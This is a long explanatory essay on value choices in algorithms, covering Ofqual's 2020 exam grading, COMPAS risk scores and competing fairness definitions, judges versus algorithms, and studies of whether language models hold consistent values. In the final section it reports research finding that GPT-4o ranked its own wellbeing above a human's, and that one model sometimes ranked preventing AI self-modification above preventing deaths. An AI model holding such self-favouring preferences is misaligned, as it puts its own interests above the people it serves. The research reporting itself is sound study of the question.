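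In its school-level equality test, Ofqual checked whether the model's errors in eight GCSE and A-level subjects varied with the proportion of a school's pupils who were female, poor or from ethnic minorities, or who had special educational needs. The effects were very small. One of the largest was in GCSE history, where an increase of ten white pupils on free school meals in every hundred pupils was associated with an over-prediction of 1.6 points at grade 4. Ofqual concluded that the model would not widen existing gaps, and said that it was not meant to narrow them either. (Fairness between groups has several definitions, which can conflict.) The chemist's case is compatible with all these results. If the model grades the best pupil at one school too low and a weaker pupil at another too high, the errors can cancel out in every average that Ofqual calculated.

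The government gave up the calculated grades after a fierce public reaction, and Boris Johnson, the prime minister, then blamed a "mutant algorithm". According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), pupils received their teachers' grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher, so the 2.2% of grades that the boards had raised, about 16,000, stood. *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023), which sets Johnson's remark as the subject of a student essay, is therefore not quite right in saying that the algorithm had no effect on the grades pupils eventually received.

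### Who put the values in order

In 2020, at least four things people want from exam grades came into conflict. They want an A to mean the same as it did in 2019, as many grades as possible to be right, each pupil to get what her own work deserves, and someone to listen to the teachers who know her.

The first of these took priority because of decisions by Parliament and the government. Parliament had made maintaining standards one of Ofqual's statutory objectives. On 31 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed Ofqual to ensure, as far as possible, that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual considered awarding more generous results. It wrote that these might be justified because giving many pupils too low a grade would do far more harm than giving them too high a grade. It allowed some generosity in the details but decided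 against general leniency, citing the minister's direction, the credibility of the grades and the interests of pupils from the years before and after, who would compete for the same places and jobs.

The first of Ofqual's five aims was accuracy, meaning that pupils should get the grades they would most likely have achieved. In a consultation, 89% of respondents supported the five aims. Ofqual compared models by the proportion of grades they predicted correctly, although the wording of the first aim sounds like a promise to each pupil. A model can score best on this measure and still be nearly certain to give the wrong grade to an exceptional pupil at an ordinary school.

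None of the aims is specifically about fairness to the individual. The third aim is to protect pupils from *systematic* disadvantage, such as that caused by poverty or ethnicity. Ofqual accepted that any method would give some people the wrong grade, and told those people they could sit an exam in the autumn.

Ofqual proposed to give the statistics more weight than teachers' grades, and 54% of respondents agreed. But it refused to change teachers' rankings, even to correct for possible bias, saying that schools were best placed to compare their own pupils. Teachers therefore had complete control over the order of their pupils but, in a large class, no say in which grade each position received.

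The fifth aim was to use a method that was transparent and easy to explain. After the consultation, Ofqual amended the list to make clear that this aim mattered less than the others.

### A political choice in technical form

The objection to such a system is that it conceals a political choice behind a technical one. This can fairly be called *values laundering*. Somebody decides that keeping results stable matters more than the risk of capping the grade of a bright pupil at a weak school. Statisticians turn that decision into an equation, and the pupil receives an A that looks like a measure of her ability in chemistry. If she asks why, the answer involves harmonic means and prediction matrices. She has no obvious way to learn that the grade depended partly on a minister's preference, or that a different preference would have produced a different grade from the same facts.

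The scarcity of top grades is a good example. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyse rules that serve people in rank order until a fixed supply runs out. Anyone ranked too low has no chance of being served, and the relative disparities between groups can grow without limit as the supply shrinks. They urge readers to judge such rules as policy interventions. Their examples include housing for homeless people, which is scarce, whereas exam boards can award any number of A*s. The chemist's school was allotted none because the minister wanted the national distribution to stay roughly where it was and Ofqual chose to achieve this school by school.

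Smaller choices went through the same process. Ofqual expected the exception for small classes to inflate results, and could have compensated by marking down everyone in larger classes. It declined because that would have lowered those pupils' grades to offset other pupils' luck. It also had to set the class-size thresholds for the exception. In its simulations, thresholds of 1 and 10 put the share of A and A* grades 0.43 percentage points above prediction, while thresholds of 10 and 20 put it 1.51 points above. Ofqual settled on 5 and 15, which gave 0.89 points. Statistics could estimate the inflation under each option, but could not determine how much was fair to accept in order to spare small classes an unreliable calculation.

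Johnson's remark fits the charge well. A mutant is something nobody intended, and this model carried out an instruction from his own government.

The first reply to the charge that Ofqual's statisticians hid a political choice is that their model did what ministers had asked for, if a little more generously. The combinations of grades that pupils received across three A-levels closely tracked those of earlier years. On this view the statisticians hid nothing, and the fault lay with the ministers' instruction or with the politicians who disowned it. This clears Ofqual of some of the blame, but it concedes that there was a political choice.

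A better reply is that writing down a ranking of values exposes it to criticism. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) lists the usual excuses for secrecy (people would game the system, the method is a trade secret, or no human can understand it) and adds that they often ignore the social benefits of disclosure. Ofqual published its equation, and anyone who can follow it can show that the best pupil in a class like the chemist's gets no A*. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) also announced three evaluation reports, released that December, that compared the calculated, teacher-assessed and final grades. If thousands of schools had each quietly decided how generous to be, there would have been no equation to criticise.

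Human experts can hide a value choice just as thoroughly. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, traces the problem in American government back to the railway regulators of the 1880s. His recent example is the revision of a single number, the limit on fine particles in the air, which took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and required a 200-page preamble. He distinguishes between outsiders' need to understand the reasons and trade-offs behind a decision and their need to identify who is responsible for it. Ofqual's report explains the reasons and trade-offs to a reader who knows some statistics and has several days to study it. But Ofqual published the full account together with the grades, too late for anyone to use it to prevent them. The documents also make it possible to separate the minister's choices from the regulator's, though a pupil with disappointing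 grades is unlikely to have known to look there.

### The price of going back to teachers

The third reply is that the alternative also involved value choices. If pupils had received only their teachers' grades, 37.7% of A-level entries would have had an A or A*, about one and a half times the share in 2019. That share had changed by one point in 2019. Pupils kept the higher of their teachers' grade and the calculated grade, so the final figure was at least that high. Universities had to choose between candidates using grades that distinguished less between them, and people who had taken their exams a year earlier had to compete with pupils whose As had been easier to get.

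Some teachers were also more generous than others. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would perform on a good day. Ofqual had had no time to train schools to a common standard, and it reported that their optimism varied. A pupil whose teachers had followed the instructions strictly, and allowed for nerves and an awkward exam paper, was now at a disadvantage against pupils whose teachers had not. After the reversal, the chemist's grade no longer depended on her school's past results, but it did depend on how optimistic her teachers were. This is hard to call neutral, although it had the clear advantage over the model that her grade was now a judgment about her.

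Human review of every disputed grade would have been a large task. The calculated results contained about 36,000 fewer A*s than teachers had proposed, so reviewers would have had at least that many cases at the top grade alone. They would have had to assess them between early June, when schools sent in their rankings, and August, often with little evidence beyond the judgement of the same teachers, whose grades had been optimistic.

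A narrower exception looks more feasible. A program could have picked out pupils who came first in their school's ranking, had GCSE results in the top tenth and attended a school whose predicted number of A*s rounded to zero. The boards could then have asked those schools for the pupils' mock exams and coursework. This would have conflicted with another of Ofqual's aims, which was to use the same method for as many pupils as possible. It would also have missed pupils who were mediocre at 16 but excellent by 18, whom only their teachers could have identified.

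## Risk scores in American courts: conflicting kinds of fairness and the judge's record

Ofqual tested its grading model for fairness by checking whether its errors fell more heavily on some groups of pupils than on others. When outsiders ran a similar check on a risk score used in American courts, they and the developer reached opposite conclusions from compatible figures. Courts are also a better place than exam boards to compare people with machines, because courts release many defendants and the records show whether the police arrested them again. In these comparisons, judges often do worse than the machines.

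### What the score predicts

COMPAS is a program that the American company Northpointe designed to help corrections departments place, supervise and treat offenders. According to ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, COMPAS scores come from 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The program rates a defendant from 1 to 10 on each of three risks: offending before trial, offending in general and violent offending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, uses the scores mainly to decide whether to hold a defendant in jail until trial. In other places, the sentencing judge receives them attached to a report on the offender's background.

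A high score describes a group of people with similar records, who have reoffended more often than others. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the state corrections department's example of an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age, and has failed on supervision before. He will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. The department expects its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the program cannot take into account. Northpointe's guide encourages staff to override the score when they disagree with it.

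Researchers who test these scores can observe only arrests, not reoffending itself. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the records will exaggerate the difference between the groups.

### One score, two audits

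In 2016 ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, kept those assessed before trial, and searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts medium and high scores together as "higher risk". Its main results were these:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
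| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share of higher-risk scores that proved right | 63% | 59% |
| Share of those not rearrested who had scored higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those rearrested who had scored low | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the last two rows that the score was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe defended the score with the row above those two, which shows that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova calls Northpointe's standard *predictive parity* and ProPublica's *error rate balance*.

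ProPublica made a mistake in assembling its two-year sample that inflated the rearrest rate to 45.1%, when it should have been 36.2%, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019). The mistake also distorts the figures for how often a higher-risk score proved right. It has little effect on the last two rows, because each covers only people who were rearrested or only people who were not, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

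The score was also a fairly weak predictor of rearrest for all defendants. Given one defendant who was rearrested and one who was not, COMPAS scored the rearrested defendant as higher risk about 64% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Northpointe itself describes results between 60% and 70% as low to moderate accuracy.

### Why both standards cannot hold

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants. If released, 500 people in group A and 200 in group B will reoffend, so the groups' *base rates* are 50% and 20%. A program flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group are reoffenders.

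| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| All flags, if 60% are right | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 10% |

The program flags the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and 40% of its flags are mistakes in each. Yet a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Group A has more reoffenders, so the program issues more flags there and makes more mistakes, which fall on a smaller number of people who would not reoffend.

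Chouldechova's equation gives the same result for any numbers:

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here *p* is the base rate, *v* is the share of flags that are right and *m* is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. For group A the formula gives 1 × ⅔ × 0.6, or 40%, and for group B it gives ¼ × ⅔ × 0.6, or 10%. If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups, only the first term can differ, so the results differ whenever the base rates do. The exception is a program whose flags are never wrong, because the middle term is then zero.

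In Broward County, the base rate of reoffending was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If white defendants had reoffended at the higher rate, with the reliability of their scores and the share of missed reoffenders unchanged, their false-alarm rate would have risen from 23% to 38%. Most of the disparity that ProPublica found is therefore to be expected under Northpointe's standard.

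Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the scores themselves, without any cut-off. They set three conditions:

- Among people in either group who receive a score of, say, 30%, about 30% should reoffend.
- People who will not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups.

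All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and they can come close to holding only if one of those conditions is close to being met. The theorem applies however the scores are produced, even if a judge estimates risk in her head, so it is no argument for preferring judges to programs.

### Why arithmetic cannot choose

The argument for predictive parity is that a flag should indicate the same chance of reoffending in every group. If 60% of flagged people in one racial group reoffend and only 30% in another, a judge who knows this has a reason to consider a defendant's race when deciding how much weight to give the flag. The argument for error rate balance is that people who would not reoffend should face the same risk of wrongful detention whatever their group, since those in group A have done nothing to deserve the additional risk.

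Equalizing false-alarm rates while keeping flags equally reliable means missing more reoffenders. Suppose a court wants to lower group A's false-alarm rate to group B's 10%, but still wants 60% of flags to be right. It can then have only 50 false alarms and 75 correct flags, so it will miss 425 of the 500 reoffenders. Chouldechova made a similar calculation for Broward County. To match the white false-alarm rate with flags as reliable as those for white defendants, the program would have to miss about 70% of the black defendants who reoffend, compared with 28% before. Many of their victims would presumably be black too. The court could instead set a higher cut-off for group A, and Chouldechova thinks it may be better in some cases to give up some predictive parity in this way. But then two people with the same score would be treated differently because of their race.

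The false-alarm rate is also limited as a measure of how a program treats individuals, because it depends on who else is arrested. Suppose police begin arresting another 500 people from group A for trivial offences, and all of them score low and never reoffend. The group's false-alarm rate falls from 40% to 20%, although the program has treated none of the original 1,000 differently. Predictive parity has a different weakness, because it takes the arrest records as given. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, more of the people flagged there will be rearrested, and the flags will appear more accurate.

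Even a court that dealt with only one group would need to choose a cut-off, like the bank that lent only to people who scored 600 or more. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the ratio is *c*, flagging someone is worthwhile when their chance of reoffending is above 1/(1 + *c*). The cut-off is therefore 28% if *c* is 2.6 and about 6% if *c* is 15. A defendant with a 20% risk would be jailed under the higher estimate but not under the lower one.

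The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova shows that if a flag brings a heavier penalty, the gap between the groups' average penalties, among people who would not reoffend, equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false-alarm rates. If flagged defendants spend ten months in jail and the others none, people who would not have reoffended spend an average of four months there in group A and one month in group B. If the flag instead brings a place on a drug treatment programme, the same disparity may favour group A. *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* describes the balance between false positives and false negatives as a value judgment that a program's designers make.

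### What the Wisconsin court required

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in La Crosse, Wisconsin, to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. His plea agreement allowed the judge to consider the dropped charges. COMPAS rated him high on all three risks. At sentencing, Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

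Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process. He said he could not check its accuracy, because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the score was based on group data and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. On accuracy, it replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers attached to his report, which included his twelve earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. This helps a defendant whose record contains an error, but not one whose arrests are recorded correctly and weighted too heavily by the formula.

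The court reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both. ProPublica's figures from Broward County, which did not use the version of COMPAS that Northpointe offers for women, support this. Among people with high scores there, 47.5% of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. On this point the court in effect preferred that a given score indicate the same risk for men and women.

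The court nevertheless restricted how judges may use the score:

- They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be.
- They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it must not be the deciding factor.
- They must explain the other factors that independently support the sentence.
- The report that contains the score must list these limits, together with several warnings. Among them are that the formula is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, that some studies question its treatment of minorities, and that nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.

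The first two rules are hard to separate. A judge who concludes that an offender cannot live safely in the community has usually decided to send him to prison. The court also allowed judges to use low scores to divert offenders from prison, which is a decision about imprisonment.

The duty to explain comes closest to providing accountability, since it gives the defendant reasons he can dispute on appeal. But Horne said at a later hearing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score, and the higher court accepted that he had given it "little or no weight". He may well have been right, but a judge who has seen three high bars on a chart cannot easily tell how much they influenced him, and an appeal court can check only whether his other reasons are good enough. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to tighten the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may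 *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson would have gone further and required judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She also admitted that the court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers for both sides how it worked and received few answers, and they had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief. The justices were therefore asking trial judges to decide how much weight to give a tool that the justices themselves could not explain. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the case, *State v. Loomis* (2017), presents risk scores as a possible solution to judges' anxiety about predicting who will reoffend. A judge looking for that reassurance may pay little attention to a list of warnings. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

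### How well judges predict

None of this shows that Horne would have predicted better without a score. Chouldechova, who helped explain the disparity in COMPAS, ends her paper by warning against giving up data-driven tools because of bad headlines. She cites many studies in which such tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgment.

That literature goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he reviewed about twenty studies that compared simple formulas with professionals' forecasts of outcomes such as success in training and reoffending on parole. The formulas did as well or better in almost all of them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove and colleagues, 2000) extended the comparison to 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Professionals were clearly more accurate in only a small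 minority of the studies.

Meehl also described the strongest argument for professional judgment. A formula may predict correctly that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will predict that he stays at home. The funeral money in the South African case was a similar fact, because it changed the meaning of the record and the form had no field for it. But people find such exceptions too often. If they override a formula for ten reasons and only one is good, they will usually do worse than if they had followed it.

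The best-known comparison of a program with judges comes from New York City, where the law made the judges' task unusually simple. They decide whether to hold defendants before trial according to whether the defendants are likely to miss their court dates (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program on bail cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that the judges had at the hearing. In their simulation, the program could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no more failures to appear.

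These figures depend on outcomes that nobody saw. A defendant who is in jail cannot miss a court date, so the data cannot show whether he would have. Suppose a man tells the judge he is leaving town, so the judge detains him. His file looks harmless, and the program would release him. If researchers estimate his risk from released defendants with similar files, they will make the program look better than it is, because those defendants probably didn't say they were leaving.

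The team partly addressed this problem by comparing lenient and strict judges who saw similar mixes of cases. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict one releases 80. The program takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and picks ten of them to detain. The researchers then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The program still outperformed the judges. This is good evidence that it ranks defendants better than judges do, but the largest gains come from the full simulation, which relied on estimated outcomes for people in jail.

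A judge who releases risky defendants may also care more about their liberty. In a separate study, Rambachan looked for mistakes that such preferences could not explain. He estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The other 80% do not necessarily predict well. The evidence on race is less clear. Kleinberg's team reported that the program could reduce both failures to appear and racial disparities in jailing, but other estimates from New York indicate that a sophisticated algorithm can discriminate against black defendants even when its training data omit race.

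Judges also disagree with one another, whereas a program gives the same output for the same input every time. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a 1981 American study in which 208 federal judges set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. All the judges agreed on whether to imprison the offender in only three cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges chosen at random would differ by almost four years on average.

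The judges in that study read short summaries and never saw a defendant, so real hearings might produce more agreement, or less. Some of the variation came from judges who were consistently harsher or more lenient than others, which suggests that they disagreed about punishment and not only about the facts. This makes the finding a bigger problem for anyone who wants judges to settle conflicts of value, because a defendant's sentence depended heavily on his judge's philosophy. A legislature could reduce the variation with sentencing guidelines, without using any predictions.

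### What judges do with a score

A program that predicts better than judges may still improve nothing if judges make the decisions. Virginia began giving sentencing judges a risk score in the early 2000s, aiming to keep the least risky quarter of its nonviolent felons out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, found that judges responded to the scores, giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

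Age was part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, yet judges were systematically lenient with them. Stevenson and Doleac connect this to the long-standing view that the young are less to blame. The judges were sentencing for blame as well as risk, so their leniency was not necessarily bad prediction, though it will count as an error in any study that measures only reoffending. The study was not a randomised trial, so its estimates depend on how well Stevenson and Doleac separated the effect of the score from other changes in Virginia's courts.

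Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override a program's recommendations. They used differences between judges to estimate what would have happened to defendants whose outcomes nobody observed. About 90% of the judges did worse than the program when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the program on both accuracy and fairness. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the program lacked and to overreact less to striking events. A court system might let only those judges override the program, but it would need years of outcomes to identify them, and it would have to explain to other defendants why their judge did not have that power.

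A recommendation may affect judges for reasons unrelated to the information it provides. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases. In her interpretation, judges who follow a recommendation can share the blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime. Automation bias would also increase agreement, but through a different mechanism. Releasing more people may well be a good result, but it is less clearly good for judges to do so because they expect to be held less accountable.

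Randomisation avoids many of these difficulties. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about 1,900 cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on a defendant's age and criminal history. Seeing it made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards.

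*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the trial, found that the score did not make decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that following the score alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge's. This conflicts with the New York result, but the New York program was a complex model fitted to local data, while the Wisconsin score is a simple tool designed for use in many places. The trial was also small and limited to a single county. Even with randomisation, nobody could observe what each defendant would have done under the decision he did not get, so the analysis relied on assumptions about those outcomes to compare the accuracy of the alternatives. The general advantage of formulas that Meehl reported therefore does not guarantee that a particular formula will make better decisions than a particular judge.

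### If the predictions were better

If the program were more accurate, so that in each group of 1,000 it found 90% of reoffenders and 90% of its flags were right, the false-alarm rate would fall from 40% to 10% in group A and from 10% to 2.5% in group B. Group A's rate would still be four times group B's, but the total number of people wrongly flagged would drop from 280 to 70. No choice between definitions of fairness could achieve this without giving up something else. Anyone who objects to risk scores on grounds of fairness therefore has a reason to want more accurate ones, and to reject human prediction where it is less accurate.

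Under Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's theorem, a program that predicted perfectly would remove the conflict between the definitions. A judge would still have to decide what to do with a man who is certain to drive without a licence again next year. The Wisconsin court noted that sentences serve several purposes, including retribution and deterrence, and that COMPAS addresses only treatment needs and the risk of reoffending. Bail in New York is closer to a pure prediction problem, since the law named one outcome for judges to consider, but someone still had to decide how many people the city should jail to prevent one missed court date.

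A risk score can settle whether youth should count for or against a defendant without anybody discussing the question. In Broward County, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to get a higher-risk score as middle-aged ones with similar records. If a 19-year-old and a 45-year-old commit the same burglary together, a judge may think the younger man deserves less punishment, while the score points towards more. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, warn that an official who can freely override a program can defeat the aims for which an institution adopted it. Virginia's judges may have defeated the legislature's aims when they were lenient with young defendants. Whether they were wrong depends on whether the legislature had meant to change how the state punishes young offenders or had only wanted a better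 forecast. A legislature that wants judges to stop treating youth as a reason for leniency can pass a law to that effect and defend it to voters.

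## Do language models have values, and can they weigh those of others?

A legislature can tell judges how much weight to give a defendant's youth, and Ofqual told the exam boards how much weight to give a school's past results. In both cases people settle a question of value before the program runs, whereas a language model will answer such a question itself if asked.

Suppose the head teacher of a state secondary school asks a language model how to treat religious dress. Some of her pupils wear headscarves and a few wear turbans. One girl wants to wear a full face veil, and a group of parents wants a uniform without any religious symbols. France has banned conspicuous religious symbols in state schools since 2004, while schools in England set their own uniform rules. It would help her to know more facts, such as how many families would leave if she banned headscarves, but people who agree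 on every fact can still disagree about the policy.

The model will probably list the arguments and, if she presses it, recommend something. This raises four separate questions: whether the model has values, whose values they are, whether it can describe the trade-off well, and whether it has the standing to settle the matter for a school. People who find a recommendation from a model absurd often say that a machine has no values, but that addresses only the first question, and the answers to the others can differ. For example, a good textbook on religious freedom can describe the trade-off although it has no values, and a tourist who walks past the school has values but no standing to set its rules.

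### Caring about an outcome and ranking it

One argument against values in machines defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important. This makes values social, whereas a program is only code, to which people attribute values because of its effects on things they care about. The bank's threshold of 600 looks prudent to its shareholders and unfair to a self-employed applicant, and reading the code will not show which of them is right. But examining a brain cell would not reveal fairness either, so the argument does not prove that the system has no values, though it is a good reason to study what the system does among people.

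Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, has a different objection. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) he distinguishes *reckoning* from *judgment*. Reckoning is calculation with representations, which computers do superbly. For Smith, judgment is deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world itself right and takes responsibility for acting well in the situation at hand. He follows the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers "don't give a damn". If the head teacher bans the face veil and the girl stops coming to school, the head teacher will have failed at something she was trying to do, whereas the model will only have produced a text.

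Smith's distinction explains why a system's fluent answer about religious freedom is weak evidence that the system is committed to it. The distinction is harder to use as a test, because people can judge another's commitment only by behaviour, such as admitting mistakes or keeping to a principle when it is inconvenient, and a machine might learn to behave in these ways.

On the functional view, a system has values, in the sense that matters to the people it affects, if it ranks outcomes consistently and acts on the ranking, whether or not it is committed to anything. The head teacher needs to know whether the model will still favour religious freedom over uniformity tomorrow, when she words the question differently or asks it to draft the policy, not whether it cares about religious freedom. This definition is broad enough to include a chess program, which few people would say has values,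 but researchers can test whether a system meets it.

### A ranking of 500 outcomes

The best-known test is in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 23 language models pairs of short statements about the world and asked which state of affairs each model would prefer. The models had to answer with only A or B. The 500 statements ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented pairs in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

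They then looked for cycles, in which a model picks the first outcome over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. If a model chose at random, a quarter of sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%.

To turn these choices into a scale, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assumed that the model's choices follow this formula:

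P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Suppose a model's utility averages 1 for a school that permits headscarves and 0 for one that bans them, and both have a variance of ½. The expression in brackets is then 1, and the formula predicts that the model will pick permission 84% of the time. The better the formula predicts a model's choices, the more the model behaves as if it had a single ranking of outcomes. The formula fit larger models better. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

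A model's ranking might not affect anything else it does, so the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether it named the one it had ranked highest. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. But the test still covered only the models' answers to questions, and answering is very different from acting.

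*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the ranking procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. On average, the fitted rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, and 98.6% of those about religion. But the paper is mainly about a gap between such rankings and the models' behaviour. This gap is a problem for the functional view, which requires a system to act on its ranking.

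### When the question changes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to choose between different numbers of lives in different countries. They calculated from its choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The figure of ten depends on the fitted curve, U(N) = *a* ln(N) + *b*, where N is the number of lives. Because utility rises with the logarithm of N, a fairly modest tilt in the model's choices, seen as a small gap between two countries' curves, can produce a shockingly large ratio of lives. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a gap of 0.7 in *b* means that two lives in one country are worth one in the other, and a gap of 2.3 means that ten are.

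The model also had no way to answer that the lives were equal. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a four-point scale, and it again favoured some over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries. This does not fully refute the earlier finding. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates, and a company may have trained the model to give the neutral answer whenever it is available. A person with a slight prejudice might also favour some lives when forced to choose, but pick the neutral answer when allowed. Still, a test that excludes the answer most people would consider right is poor evidence of what a model would do when that answer is allowed.

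Even the layout of a question can affect a model's answer. Khan and colleagues put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They reversed the order of the possible answers, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. Either change often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose people had answered the same questions (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). A finding that a model's opinions are closer to those of Germans than of Nigerians may therefore result from the order in which the answers were listed.

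Those five models date from 2024 and early 2025. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, alongside models from 2024, and varied the task as well as the wording. Five models each chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes in five settings: with no context, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The overall rankings barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and human life and self-preservation were among the less stable topics. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay.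 It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other settings.

Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much the ratio between two outcomes' utilities varied across the five settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Some pairs varied far more, but these deserve less weight because a ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero.

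A defender of the functional view can reply that people also write differently for a newspaper than for their friends. A model drafting a Reddit post may be imitating Reddit users, in which case its choices reveal their values as much as its own. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate these explanations. The distinction makes little practical difference to the head teacher. If she asks for advice, then a policy and finally a letter to parents, the model may give religious freedom a different weight each time.

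Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, tested whether a model still prefers an option when that option is strengthened. Suppose a model would rather let pupils wear religious dress in half of a country's schools than build a new park. If it likes the first option because of the freedom it gives pupils, it should also prefer allowing religious dress in three-quarters of schools to building the park. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 turn outcomes from the earlier study into series of seven statements, ordered from the weakest version of an outcome to the strongest, and kept the 100 series that passed their checks. They compared every version with 30 statements from outside the series, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

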